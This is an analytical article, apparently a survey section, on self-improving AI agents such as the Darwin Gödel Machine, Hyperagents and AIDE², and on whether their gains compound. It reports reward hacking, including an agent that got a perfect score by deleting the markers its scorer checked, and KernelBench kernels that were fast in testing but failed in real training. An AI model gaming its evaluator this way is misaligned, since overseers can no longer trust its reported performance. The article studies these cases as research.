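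The assumption is reasonable up to a point, since better editing tools also help an agent change its own code. But self-editing also involves deciding what to change. SWE-bench mostly tests whether an agent can carry out a repair, because the agent is given a bug report that describes the problem. Robeyns and colleagues found that a key difficulty was getting the agent to think of new and feasible improvements. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, o1 proposed the improvements using instructions that the agents could not edit, so the agents could not improve that step even if they became better at coding.

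In the Polyglot run, o3-mini solved the exercises, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet edited the scaffold. Zelikman and colleagues had already noted that an improver can get better at ordinary tasks without getting better at improving itself.

### What can each system edit?

No experiment described here changed the model's weights. The systems differ in how much of the improvement process they can edit. STOP is the least capable as a coding agent, but its improver contains the prompt that asks for improvements, so it can rewrite that prompt. The Darwin Gödel Machine can rewrite a whole coding agent but cannot change how it picks parent agents or how o1 diagnoses failures.

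Some systems loosen these limits. Ren and colleagues describe Live-SWE-agent, which changes its own tools during a task. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Gödel Agent and Hyperagents can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. Letting an agent edit its evaluator is riskier. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes one side experiment in which an agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the scoring code looked for.

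| System | What it can edit | Model | Evaluator | Selection rule | Instructions for self-editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel machine (theoretical) | Its entire program | No language model | Editable with proof | Proof of higher utility, itself editable with proof | Editable with proof |
| Self-Taught Optimizer | The improver program | Frozen | Fixed | The improver's way of choosing among candidates is editable, but the outer loop always adopts its output | Editable |
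| Self-Improving Coding Agent | The agent's code, tools and prompts | Frozen | Fixed | Fixed, highest utility | The agent's prompts are editable, but the outer loop sets the task |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's code, tools and prompts | Frozen | Fixed | Fixed, including the archive and choice of parent | Fixed prompt for o1's diagnosis |
| Self-Harness | Listed parts of the scaffold | Frozen | Fixed | Fixed, neither score may fall | Fixed procedure for grouping failures and requesting edits |

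## Does improving itself make an agent a better improver?

An agent that rewrites its own scaffold and then scores higher has become better at its tasks, but the third premise of the modern argument also requires it to become better at making further changes. The strongest evidence that this can happen comes from Hyperagents, a 2026 experiment in which improvers that had rewritten themselves did far better in a new domain than the original improver. But the original improver was very weak, and the experiment did not show the gains compounding.

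### Why a rising score is not enough

An improver that never changes can also produce a rising score. Suppose it writes scaffolds whose true scores vary at random around 40%, with a standard deviation of 4 points. The best of 10 will average about 46%, and the best of 100 about 50%. The best score so far keeps rising, although the hundredth scaffold is on average no better than the first. If the improver builds on its best scaffold each time, the score can rise faster because the improvements add up, but the improver still gets no better at finding them.

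A control with a fixed improver isolates the effect of improving the improver. In the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment, the self-editing system scored 11 percentage points higher on SWE-bench than such a control, but cost about twice as much.

*SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026) ran a closer comparison. Its agent, adapted from the Darwin Gödel Machine's, edited itself for ten rounds without seeing benchmark tasks or scores. Instead, it read records of earlier editing sessions, including the reasoning, tool calls and code changes. Two lines of agents evolved side by side, and each could read the other's records. In the control, the original agent read the same kind of records and made every edit.

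The table shows the percentage of 120 SWE-bench Verified tasks solved, averaged over the two final agents.

| Models | Starting agent | Fixed improver | Self-editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 | 81.7 | 83.8 | 86.7 |
| GPT-5.6 | 75.0 | 74.6 | 76.2 |

Self-editing did better with both model families, but only by 7 successes in 240 attempts with DeepSeek and 4 in 240 with GPT. Gaps this small could easily be due to chance, and each result comes from a single search. Yang and colleagues call for tests of how consistently the gains appear across independent searches. Such tests would be affordable, since a search cost $4.03 with DeepSeek and $6.52 with GPT.

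The edits are more informative. In one DeepSeek run with two lines of agents, an agent in the first line shortened long lines of search output by keeping only the beginning and end, which could cut out matching text in the middle. In the next round, the second line read the record of that change and centred each excerpt on the match. One round later, the first line reproduced the fault and adopted the fix.

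The GPT agents built a tool for reading the editing records, and in later rounds they added filters and linked each tool call to its result. The final agents did not use the tool on any of 269 benchmark tasks. It could only help with self-editing, so it would not directly raise a task score.

### Does a good agent have good descendants?

Most self-editing systems favour agents with high task scores when they choose which agent to edit next. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tested whether those scores predict how good an agent's descendants will be. They took the name from the biologist Julian Huxley, who wrote about clades, groups made up of an ancestor and all its descendants. Their measure, clade-metaproductivity, is

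CMP(a) = expected value of [the highest score in a's clade when the search ends]

An agent with a mediocre score can have a high CMP if its changes lead to much better agents later. In principle, Schmidhuber's Gödel machine needs information about these later effects before it accepts a change. Wang and colleagues prove that a system with exact CMP values could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine under simplifying assumptions, including that only the final agent's score matters and that searching for proofs uses no resources.

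Nobody can know the exact value in advance, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates it from the tests run so far:

estimated CMP = tests passed by the whole clade / tests taken by the whole clade

Suppose agent A passes 6 of 10 tests, and its three children pass 3, 4 and 5. Together, A and its children form a clade that has passed 18 of 40 tests, or 45%. Agent B passes only 4 of 10, but its children pass 6, 7 and 7, so its clade has passed 60%. A system that ranks agents only by their own scores would rank A above B, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine would usually edit B.

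The system makes this choice by Thompson sampling. For each clade, it draws a random success rate that fits the test results so far. It then edits the agent whose clade has the highest draw. A clade with few tests has a wide range of plausible rates, so it sometimes gets the highest draw even if its average is low. As the budget runs out, the draws stay closer to the averages and the system explores less. It also tests agents one task at a time, so it can stop testing a poor agent early. The rule for creating new agents allows about 55 for every 800 tests.

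After running each system, the researchers calculated the correlation between its guiding measure for each agent and the best score among that agent's descendants. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect prediction and 0 would mean none. The calculation gives more weight to agents with more tests.

| System's guiding measure | SWE-bench Verified (60 tasks) | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | 0.44 | 0.27 |
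| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 0.78 | 0.63 |

A correlation of 0.44 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the descendants' best scores. This is evidence against both earlier systems' assumption that skill at coding tasks is a good guide to skill at self-editing. But the correlations are positive, so task scores are still somewhat useful. The correlations are probably weak partly because of noise, since an agent's score on a few dozen tasks is a rough measure of its ability.

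The clade measure's prediction task was easier because it used the scores of some descendants to predict the best score of others. Wang and colleagues removed the most closely related results from each estimate to make the comparison fairer. When they counted every agent equally, the clade measure's lead on SWE-bench shrank, with a correlation of 0.51 against 0.44 and 0.41 for the other two measures, but its correlation on Polyglot rose to 0.87.

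CMP also mixes an agent's skill as an editor with the quality of its own code. Descendants inherit the agent's tools and prompts, so they may score well even if the agent was a poor editor. An agent that the system edits often also has more descendants, and so more chances of a lucky high score. An agent with a high CMP is therefore a good starting point for further search, but not necessarily a good improver.

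*Updating a scaffold and using it*

Another 2026 study, by Lin and colleagues, found that a model's ability to write useful scaffold updates did not reliably track its ability to benefit from them or to solve tasks, according to the online guide *Harness Self-Evolution*. AlphaSignal's *10 Layers of Self-Improving Harness Stack* reports that stronger and weaker models differed by at most 3.1 points in how well they wrote updates. If that holds generally, making an agent much better at tasks would make it only slightly better at improving scaffolds. But it may not hold for harder design work. In the Meta-Agent Challenge, where models had to build agents from a blank template, replacing Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.7 raised results by 13 to 17 points.

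*Results of choosing by descendants*

Wang and colleagues gave all three systems the same starting agent and up to 800 tests. On 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the score rose from 40.0% to 56.7% with the Huxley-Gödel Machine, 53.3% with the Darwin Gödel Machine and 50.0% with the Self-Improving Coding Agent, which hit repeated errors after 360 tests. On Polyglot, the score rose from 20.3% to 30.5%, 27.1% and 25.4%, in the same order. The Huxley-Gödel Machine beat the Darwin Gödel Machine by only about two tasks on each benchmark, which could be luck. It also used less than half as much processor time as the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench and about a seventh as much on Polyglot, partly because it ran edits and tests in parallel.

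A longer search, with 8,000 tests on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, raised GPT-5 mini's score from 53.2% to 61.4%. The new scaffold also raised the model's score from 34.8% to 40.1% on 207 SWE-bench Lite tasks that the search had not used. With the same model, SWE-agent, a leading human-designed scaffold, solved one fewer of those 207 tasks (39.6%).

These results support choosing agents by their descendants, but they do not show how much self-editing contributed, because the agents in all three systems edited themselves.

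### Making the improver editable

The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents could not change the instructions another model used to diagnose their failures. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed this limit in *Hyperagents*. Jenny Zhang also led the Darwin Gödel Machine work.

A hyperagent is a single program that contains both a task agent and an improver, and the improver can edit the whole program, including itself. The system keeps the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive and a similar rule for choosing parents. That rule, the model, the tasks and the scoring stay fixed in the main experiments.

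The starting program was deliberately simple. The task agent made one model call and returned the answer. The improver had a command line and a file editor, and it received the location of the code, the earlier test results and the number of rounds left. Its whole instruction was to "modify any part of the codebase", and it was not told to make the agent better.

On Polyglot, where the Darwin Gödel Machine was already strong, the new system did about as well. Its median score on the full benchmark rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, compared with a rise from 14.2% to 30.7% for the older system. The researchers then ran both systems for 100 rounds on two other kinds of work at once:

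- **Paper review:** The agent reads an AI research paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. The score is the share of correct predictions.
- **Robot training:** The agent writes a reward function, a formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot's behaviour so that the robot can learn from it. During the search, the goal was to walk forward. In the final test, it was to raise the robot's body as high as possible, which works best if the robot jumps.

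The table shows median scores on the final test tasks over five runs, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| System | Paper review | Robot training |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed improver | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, customised by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
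| Existing human design | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The full system significantly beat the version with a fixed improver on both tasks. Self-editing showed a much clearer advantage here than in SelfSearch or the original Darwin Gödel Machine experiment.

However, a person could get much of the same benefit by writing better instructions. In the customised Darwin Gödel Machine, the researchers rewrote the diagnosis instructions to suit the new tasks. Hyperagents had higher medians than this version, but the differences were not statistically significant. The experiment shows that a system can produce on its own something close to an expert's instructions.

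### Measuring the improver directly

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the evolved improvers were better in a domain they had never seen. They introduced a measure called improvement@k, the best gain that a fixed improver achieves within k new agents:

imp@k = score of the best of k new agents − score of the starting agent

If the starting agent scores 0.20 and the best of 50 new agents scores 0.55, imp@50 is 0.35. The researchers chose the best agent on one set of tasks and measured its gain on another, so a lucky choice should not inflate the result. They also reset the improver after every step, so two improvers that start from the same agent and have the same number of attempts can differ only in how well they improve agents. Seong and colleagues had proposed much the same test but had not run it.

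The new domain was grading solutions to problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The grader reads a problem, a reference solution, marking guidelines and a proposed answer, then awards 0, 1, 6 or 7 points. Its score is the share of its grades that match those of human experts.

From each of the five earlier runs on paper review and robot training, the researchers picked the hyperagent whose descendants had improved on it most, giving less weight to distant descendants. A 10-point gain over the hyperagent counted as 6 points for a child and 3.6 for a grandchild. Unlike CMP, this rule measures how much the descendants gained over their ancestor, so an agent does not get credit for inheriting a high score.

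They then transferred the whole hyperagent, only its improver, only its task agent, or nothing, in which case they used the original improver and task agent.

| What the researchers transferred | Median imp@50 | All five runs, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.000 | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00, 0.01, 0.13 |
| Only the task agent | 0.100 | 0.00, 0.00, 0.10, 0.19, 0.56 |
| Only the improver | 0.620 | 0.55, 0.57, 0.62, 0.63, 0.66 |
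| The whole hyperagent | 0.630 | 0.54, 0.60, 0.63, 0.63, 0.63 |

All ten runs with an evolved improver gained at least 0.54, compared with only one of the ten runs without it. Almost all the benefit came from the improver. Agents from the customised Darwin Gödel Machine had a median imp@50 of 0.0 in the same test, so they carried over almost no ability to improve agents in the new domain.

The improvers had modified themselves in several useful ways. Some started by reading the latest test results and calculating the success rate, and they rewrote their instruction to make finding and fixing weaknesses the goal. Others built a tracker that compared recent scores with older ones. One adjusted its strategy to the remaining budget, making large changes early and cautious ones near the end.

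Another improver kept written notes between rounds. In one entry, it wrote that its most accurate paper reviewer, at 63%, was too harsh, while a more balanced one scored 61%, and it planned to combine them. In a later entry, it wrote that a change had gone too far. The reviewer now accepted 94% of papers, and its accuracy had fallen to 52%. The improver then wrote stricter criteria for rejection.

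These habits transferred partly because none of them is specific to reviewing papers or training robots. But the test domain, grading proofs, was also fairly similar to reviewing papers, since both involve judging a document against criteria. Transfer to very different work, such as designing experiments, could be weaker.

### How much of the gain was repair?

The starting grader scored zero because the scoring program could not read the format of its answers. The underlying model, OpenAI's o4-mini, may have been able to grade many of the solutions. With the right format, choosing one of the four grades at random would score 0.25 on average, so a large part of the 0.63 gain may have come from fixing the format.

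The paper review task had the same fault. Guessing "accept" or "reject" at random would score 0.5 if the answers were in a readable format, so the rise from 0.0 to 0.710 makes the improvement in judgement look far larger than it was. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the zero reflects a failure of the interface and that part of the early gain came from the agent learning to use it.

Fixing the format still requires some skill as an improver. The original improver had 50 attempts in each run and mostly failed, while the evolved ones succeeded every time. But fixing the format raises the score from near zero to perhaps 0.5, so a modest difference in skill could produce a large difference in score. A result of 0.630 against 0.0 therefore does not mean that the evolved improvers were hundreds of times better.

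The search rules made early progress even harder. The system first tested each new grader on 10 tasks, and tested it further only if it got at least one right. Until some agent produced readable answers, every agent scored zero, so the scores couldn't distinguish promising changes from useless ones.

A fairer test would start from a grader with working output and an improver that knows its goal. Only part of this test has been run. An evolved improver started from ProofAutoGrader, an existing human-designed grader that scored 0.670, and worked on it for 200 rounds. The score rose to 0.700, or three more correct grades out of 100. On the full benchmark, which includes tasks from the search, accuracy rose from 0.561 to 0.601. The evolved improver could therefore improve a good human-designed grader, but its gain was about a twentieth of what it achieved from the broken start. Some of this drop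 is expected, because gains are harder to find from a higher starting score.

The improvers ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now several generations old. Today's best models would probably fix an output format even with the original one-line instruction. That would raise the fixed improver's score and shrink the gap, unless better models also produced better self-edits.

Counting attempts rather than computation may also favour the evolved improvers. An improver that analyses results and keeps notes can use more computation for each new agent than one that makes a quick edit, and a hyperagent can decide how many variants to try before it submits one. A comparison using equal computation would show how much of the gain came from better methods rather than extra work.

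### A head start or compounding?

In a final experiment, the improvers could keep editing themselves while working on the grading task. Five runs started from the transferred hyperagents and five from the original program. After 200 rounds, the median score was 0.640 for the runs that started from the transferred hyperagents and 0.610 for those that started from the original program, a difference that was not statistically significant.

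The fresh runs had developed their own improvers and almost caught up, so the transferred hyperagents' advantage looks like a head start. The transferred hyperagents began with habits that the fresh runs were able to discover within 200 rounds.

The results also level off. With the evolved improvers frozen, the best graders reached 0.630 after 50 steps. Another 150 rounds, with the improvers still able to change, brought the median only to 0.640. These were separate sets of runs, so the comparison is rough, but there is no sign that continued self-editing sped up progress.

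The result does not rule out compounding either, because there may have been little room left to improve on this task. ProofAutoGrader scored 0.670 and the best grader in the study scored 0.700, which suggests that o4-mini could not score much higher with the methods the agents tried. Near such a ceiling, a brilliant improver and an ordinary one would get almost the same scores. Zhang and colleagues make a similar point about saturation. They also interpret the slightly higher median as a sign that improvements could accumulate across runs, which is optimistic given the overlap between the two groups.

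A better test would save frozen copies of the improver after, say, 0, 50, 100 and 150 rounds of self-editing, then give each copy the same starting agent, the same budget and a task whose score has no maximum. If their gains were 10, 60, 61 and 61 units, self-editing would have fixed a bad improver once and then stopped helping. If the gains were 10, 20, 40 and 80, every 50 rounds would have doubled the gain the improver produced. Hyperagents measured only the equivalent of the first two points, so its results can't show whether the gains would level off or keep growing.

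The paper says that its experiments used fixed tasks, frozen models and fixed rules for testing agents, and that the results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement".

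## Can an AI research agent make itself better at AI research?

Most self-editing systems choose agents by how well they fix bugs or solve exercises, so their results provide little evidence about the fourth premise of the modern argument, that the gains extend to AI research. AIDE², which the start-up Weco AI described in a September 2026 paper, chooses agents by how well they do AI research tasks. In eight days it turned a simple research agent into one that matched or beat an agent Weco's engineers had developed over two years. But the agent doing the rewriting never changed during that run, and a separate test of an evolved agent in that role was inconclusive.

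### Two loops and two scores

AIDE is Weco's research agent. A user gives it a working program and a way to score it, such as model-training code and the trained model's accuracy, and the agent edits the program to raise the score. Srikanth and colleagues began with a pared-down version, AIDE₀, which can draft a new approach, debug a program that crashed, or improve one that works. It always builds on its highest-scoring attempt so far.

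In the inner loop, each task has a fixed dollar budget, which pays for model calls and the computing time to run the programs. When the money runs out, the agent submits one of its attempts.

While it works, the agent sees only a public score. A private score, calculated on data the agent never sees, measures the program it submits. Suppose the task is to predict house prices. The public score might come from 1,000 houses and the private score from another 1,000, so a program that exploits quirks of the first set would do worse on the second. The agent's grade is its average private score over all T tasks:

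g(a) = (1/T) × Σₜ private score of agent a's submission on task t

The system runs each task several times and averages the results.

The outer loop applies the same procedure to the agent's own code, with g as the score. An improver reads the earlier agents and their grades and rewrites the best one. The system grades the new agent and keeps it only if it beats the best grade so far. The researchers set this rule in advance, and no agent could change it.

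The improver was Weco's production agent, which its engineers had built over two years and which ran on Claude Opus 4.7. The task agents ran on Gemini 3 Flash, which did at least as well as more expensive models at the same budgets. Testing a rewrite cost much more than proposing one, so it made sense to use the expensive model only for proposals.

The selection benchmark covered training machine-learning models, solving contest-style optimisation problems, and improving the scaffolds of other agents. The last task closely resembles the improver's own job, so an agent that does better on the benchmark may also be a better improver. This is a weaker assumption than the one behind the Darwin Gödel Machine, that an agent better at fixing bugs is also better at editing itself.

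The fixed budget keeps the comparison fair and also rewards spending less on each attempt. Suppose a task has a budget of $5 and each attempt costs 10 cents, so the agent can make 50 attempts. If 8 of those 10 cents go to rereading earlier attempts, and a rewrite cuts that to 1 cent, each attempt costs 3 cents and the agent can make 166.

Hiding the private score from the task agent also mattered. About a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had a higher public score than the best agent at the time, so a system without private scores might have kept them. The improver did see the private scores, however, so its 99 attempts to raise them could still produce some overfitting to those scores.

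### The eight-day run

The run produced 99 rewrites of the original agent. The system accepted seven of them, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, and the best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's production agent scored 0.749 on the same tasks.

About three-fifths of the rise (0.046 out of 0.075) only brought the pared-down agent level with the production agent. The remaining 0.029 went beyond what Weco's engineers had achieved.

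The seven accepted rewrites raised the grade by about 0.011 on average. Srikanth and colleagues treat differences of 0.004 to 0.007 as within the noise, so one or two of the seven may have scored higher only by luck. The total rise is much larger than the noise, but the grade of the best-scoring of 99 attempts will tend to overstate its quality.

Two repeat runs accepted two and four rewrites, so the loop found improvements every time. But the results on other benchmarks all come from the run that accepted the most rewrites, and we don't know whether the best agents from the other two runs would have done as well.

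Describing the result as eight days of machine work beating two years of human work would be misleading, because those two years also produced the improver. The starting agent was a simplified version of an older Weco agent, so it inherited the tree search. People also chose the tasks, wrote the scoring rules and set the budgets.

The improver also did not use any of its own discoveries. After step 47, for example, the production agent was rewriting a better task agent, but its own scaffold had not changed. On the August survey's five-level scale, this part of the experiment reaches level 3, in which a system improves without help but its improvement mechanism stays fixed. Srikanth and colleagues call the loop recursive because each accepted rewrite becomes the agent that the next round edits. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a paper on reusable skills for robots and other embodied agents,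 classifies AIDE² more modestly, among systems that improve "an external artifact while the model stays frozen".

### What the improver changed

Step 85 produced the final agent, AIDE₈₅, which differs from AIDE₀ mainly in how it searches and what it puts in its prompts.

AIDE₀ could spend most of its budget polishing one early idea. AIDE₈₅ labels each attempt with one of five styles: conservative, aggressive rewrite, ensemble, tuned specialist, or simple and robust. In most steps it chooses a style with UCB1, a standard rule for dividing effort between options that look good and options it has hardly tried. In its usual form, the rule picks the option with the highest value of

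average score + √(2 ln N / n)

where n is the number of times the agent has tried that option and N is the total number of tries. Suppose one style has averaged 0.70 over 50 tries and another 0.60 over 5. Their values are about 1.10 and 1.87, so the rule picks the second, because five tries are too few to dismiss it. In the other 30% of steps, AIDE₈₅ picks a style at random, with better odds for styles that have produced high scores. It then builds on the best attempt in the chosen style.

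Every five steps, AIDE₈₅ also takes its best attempt overall and continues it in a different style. This lets the agent change direction when one approach stops improving results, without throwing away a good solution.

The second major change was to the prompts. AIDE₀ put the code and output of every earlier attempt into each drafting and improvement prompt, so the prompts kept growing. AIDE₈₅ included only a short summary of the original program and recent attempts. By the end of a run, its prompts were about 7 times shorter than AIDE₀'s on MLE-Bench and about 50 times shorter on ALE-Bench. They were also considerably shorter than the production agent's.

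AIDE₈₅ also adds a "failure memory". If at least 15% of its attempts have crashed, it puts up to three recurring error messages into its prompts so that the model can avoid repeating the mistakes. Otherwise, it leaves them out to save space.

Some of this fixed a plain defect in AIDE₀, which stopped working when its history outgrew the model's maximum input. The defect ended five of its runs on one held-out benchmark, and a competent engineer would have spotted it quickly. The search policy is a better sign of skill, though it too combines known techniques, and its central rule dates from 2002.

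The improver tried many other known methods, but they were rejected because they lowered the grade. A tournament in which a language model judged pairs of attempts lowered it by 0.090, and separate populations of programs that occasionally exchanged members lowered it by 0.021. Majority voting among several answers, which won most of the Meta-Agent Challenge's question-answering domains, lowered it by at least 0.031 in every listed version. In its notes, the improver attributed this loss to the money spent on extra votes, which could have paid for more search.

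Not everything in AIDE₈₅ is useful. One rule penalises unusually high scores, to avoid submitting a program that scored well by luck. When Srikanth and colleagues replayed the rule on the held-out runs, they found it had never changed which program the agent submitted. They write that they can't tell which other parts of the agent matter and which are leftovers from earlier steps.

Another change fixed a fault in one task's test. The task's private scoring script crashed on all its test cases whenever one failed, and AIDE₈₅ contains a small patch that prevents this. The researchers point out that the system fixed the fault instead of exploiting it. But the patch could have raised AIDE₈₅'s grade on that task without making it better at research, and they do not report how much of the total rise came from the patch. The held-out benchmarks are therefore a better guide to the agent's ability.

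### Results on held-out benchmarks

Srikanth and colleagues tested four agents on benchmarks that the search had not used. AIDE₄₇ is the best agent from the first half of the run. ALE-Bench contains programming-contest problems, and MLE-Bench contains machine-learning problems. FML-Bench has 18 tasks based on realistic research code, in areas such as privacy, robustness and continual learning. In the WeatherBench 2 task, which is unlike anything in the selection benchmark, agents improve the core of a physics-based weather model. Higher scores are better, and the figures after ± are standard errors.

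| Agent | ALE-Bench | MLE-Bench | FML-Bench | WeatherBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE₀ (start) | 1,536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 0.262 ± 0.205 |
| AIDE₄₇ | 1,713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 0.798 ± 0.003 |
| AIDE₈₅ (final) | 1,790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 0.793 ± 0.005 |
| Production agent | 1,511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 19.6 ± 1.0 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

Both evolved agents beat AIDE₀ on all four, so the search found improvements that generalise. The FML-Bench runs used GPT-5.4 and the weather runs used Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the gains also did not depend on the model used in the search.

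The comparison with the production agent is more mixed. AIDE₈₅ leads it by nearly eight standard errors on ALE-Bench, but the production agent was an easy baseline there because, despite two years of engineering, it did no better than AIDE₀. On MLE-Bench, AIDE₈₅ leads by only about one standard error, though AIDE₄₇'s lead is larger and probably real.

FML-Bench is arguably the closest of the four benchmarks to ordinary AI research, and the agents tied on it. It is also the only one that limited steps instead of spending. Shorter prompts allow more attempts under a dollar budget but not under a step limit, which may be why the evolved agents had no lead. If so, they would still have reached the same score for less money.

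The weather result is large but comes from three runs on one task. Both evolved agents found the same family of changes to the model's numerical methods in every run. The other two agents found a comparable solution in at most one run each. The evolved agents therefore seem to have been more reliable at finding a good idea that the others could also find.

AIDE₄₇ scored slightly higher than the final agent on MLE-Bench and WeatherBench 2, but both differences are within one standard error. Srikanth and colleagues note that the system chose agents by their average score over varied tasks, so a rewrite could raise the average while lowering some scores. In the second half of the run, after step 47, the ALE-Bench score clearly rose, but the other three benchmarks showed no detectable gain. Even steady progress would have been surprising from an improver that never got better, so this slowdown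 is not evidence against compounding.

Every task, including the held-out ones, gives the agent a program to edit and a score to raise. Much AI research has this form, such as making a model train faster. The results do not cover choosing what to study, or work whose success is hard to score.

### Reward hacking

A search that selects for high scores could easily produce agents that cheat. To check for this, the researchers used KernelBench, in which agents write faster versions of kernels, the small programs that run a neural network's operations on a graphics chip. The agent sees how fast its kernel runs in isolation. The researchers then put the kernel into the code that trains a real model. They counted a case as reward hacking if the kernel was more than 2% faster in isolation but crashed in training or lost over half of its speed-up there.

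The rate fell from 55% for AIDE₀ to 39% for AIDE₄₇ and 32% for AIDE₈₅, compared with 39% for the production agent. With only 38 combinations of kernel and training code, these percentages represent about 21, 15, 12 and 15 cases. The fall from 21 to 12 is probably real, but AIDE₈₅'s three-case lead over the production agent could be due to chance.

Weco had published different figures in July. According to Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026), a software company's blog post about that announcement, the rate fell from 63% to 34%, compared with 42% for the production agent. The rate fell in both versions, but the exact figures evidently depend on how Weco measured them.

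The definition covers ordinary failures to generalise as well as deliberate cheating, since both can produce a kernel that works well on a fixed test and poorly elsewhere. One simple explanation for the fall is that every AIDE₈₅ prompt that asks for code now includes a reminder that hidden data will decide the score and that the model should prefer solutions that generalise. Srikanth and colleagues say they cannot identify which rewrites lowered the rate. A simple test would be to add only that reminder to AIDE₀ and measure whether the rate falls.

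### The ignition test

The gains can compound only if an evolved agent runs the outer loop better than the agent that discovered it. Srikanth and colleagues compare the two directly in what they call the "ignition test". They used AIDE₄₇ as the improver in three runs and the production agent in three others. Each run lasted 50 steps and started with AIDE₄₇ as the task agent, so only the improver differed.

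The average final grade was 0.780 with AIDE₄₇ as the improver and 0.782 with the production agent. AIDE₄₇'s average reached its final level after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the production agent. The individual runs varied too much for the researchers to conclude that either agent was better or that AIDE₄₇ was faster.

A clear win for AIDE₄₇ would have been strong evidence for the third premise, because the search had never tested agents in the improver's role. Weco could then have promoted AIDE₄₇ to improver and continued with a better one. But one promotion would not show that the gains compound, because the advantage might shrink with each later promotion.

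A clear loss would have meant that an agent can get better at AI research tasks without becoming a good designer of research agents. Weco would then do better to keep its production agent as the designer, and the loop would depend on people to improve that agent.

A well-established tie would partly support the case for recursive self-improvement. It would show that an automated search had produced an improver as good as one that experts built over two years, so the loop could continue without the human-built one, though progress would be no faster than before.

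The result rules out an obvious collapse in AIDE₄₇'s ability to do the job, but either agent could still be modestly better.

*Why six runs could not settle it*

The grade that decides whether to keep a rewrite is noisy, because a task agent may find a good idea in one run and miss it in the next, and the same program can get different scores. If a lucky grade leads the system to accept a poor rewrite, every later step builds on it, and better agents may fail to beat its inflated score. Two runs with identical improvers can therefore end with very different results.

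With n runs per improver, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

s × √(2/n)

where s is the standard deviation of the final grades. Suppose s is 0.01, an invented but plausible figure. With three runs each, the standard error is about 0.008, so a true advantage of 0.004 would be invisible. To make 0.004 equal to two standard errors would take 50 runs for each improver. At the main run's pace, each 50-step run takes about four days, and the system has to test every rewrite on the whole selection benchmark. The six runs the researchers did complete already included about three times as many steps as the main run. They also wanted to check the best agent from each run on the held-out benchmarks, which would have cost still more.

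More runs might not have been enough, because the final grades may have been close to a ceiling, as in the Hyperagents experiment. The main run also continued from AIDE₄₇, with the production agent as the improver, and ended at 0.778, almost the same as the two averages in the ignition test. If Gemini 3 Flash can't do much better than 0.78 on these tasks, the number of steps needed to reach a given grade is a better measure than the final grade. AIDE₄₇ looked twice as fast on that measure. A real twofold advantage would matter a great deal, since it would halve the steps needed in each round. But with three runs each, a single early success can shift the average by many steps.

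The test also can't show how much evolution improved AIDE₄₇ as an improver, because it compared AIDE₄₇ with the production agent instead of with its ancestor, AIDE₀. Nobody reported how well AIDE₀ does as an improver. If it does poorly, 47 steps of evolution produced a large gain, raising its descendant to roughly the level of a strong human-built improver. If it does as well as AIDE₄₇, evolution added nothing, and the performance may come mostly from Claude Opus 4.7, whatever scaffold surrounds it. Hyperagents did compare evolved improvers with their ancestor and found a large difference, but that ancestor was very weak. Running AIDE₀ as a third improver would show how much the search changed the ability to improve agents, which is the ability that matters for recursion.

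AIDE₄₇ may also have been at a disadvantage because improving agents differs from the tasks it was evolved on. A task agent can often make a hundred or more quick attempts, while each step of the outer loop takes about two hours. The outer loop also always edits the best agent so far, so an evolved agent's skill at choosing which attempt to build on may not help much.

### Outside evidence

No independent team appears to have repeated the experiment. *From Vanishing Gradients to Recursive Self-Improvement*, a November 2026 survey, lists the eight-day run among "empirically documented results", but it relies on Weco's figures. All five researchers on the paper work for Weco, and the paper does not mention releasing the code.

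Weco also has a commercial reason to want the result. It sells a platform on which AI agents optimise customers' code, prompts and models. It raised $8 million in seed funding in 2025, according to the conference page for *How Autoresearch Is Changing ML Research* (Jiang, 2026), a talk by its chief executive. A system that automatically improves research agents is good publicity for the platform, even when the agent it beats is Weco's own. Weco also chose the baseline, most of the comparisons and the run to report in detail. The central numbers still deserve some trust, because the paper reports the ties, the failed proposals and the inconclusive test alongside the successes.

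Weco's claim was also narrower than some of the headlines. On the company's own scale, level 1 means sustained gains that generalise and beat a fair human baseline, and level 2 means ignition. According to Noqta, Weco claimed only level 1 and wrote that it was "not near an intelligence explosion with the current system".

Commentators in China made the same distinction. Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* ("How is AI learning step by step to improve itself?", 2026) accepts that AIDE² made net gains but finds no evidence that the improved agent is better at improving other agents. 卡皮巴拉在硅谷, in *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* ("How does AI 'teach itself'?", 2026), stresses that people still set the goals, the tests and the budget.

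*RSI-Env* (2026) gives some indirect evidence from an environment in which agents can change both their scaffolds and their models' weights. In one case, an agent rewrote its scaffold and raised its score on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, from 82.0% to 85.0%. The updated agent then wrote 48 training examples for its own model, which raised the score to 88.0%. The improved system thus carried out the next improvement, which never happened in AIDE²'s main run. But the two gains were equal, the second came from training instead of scaffold editing, and there was no control run to measure what the original agent would have achieved in the second step.

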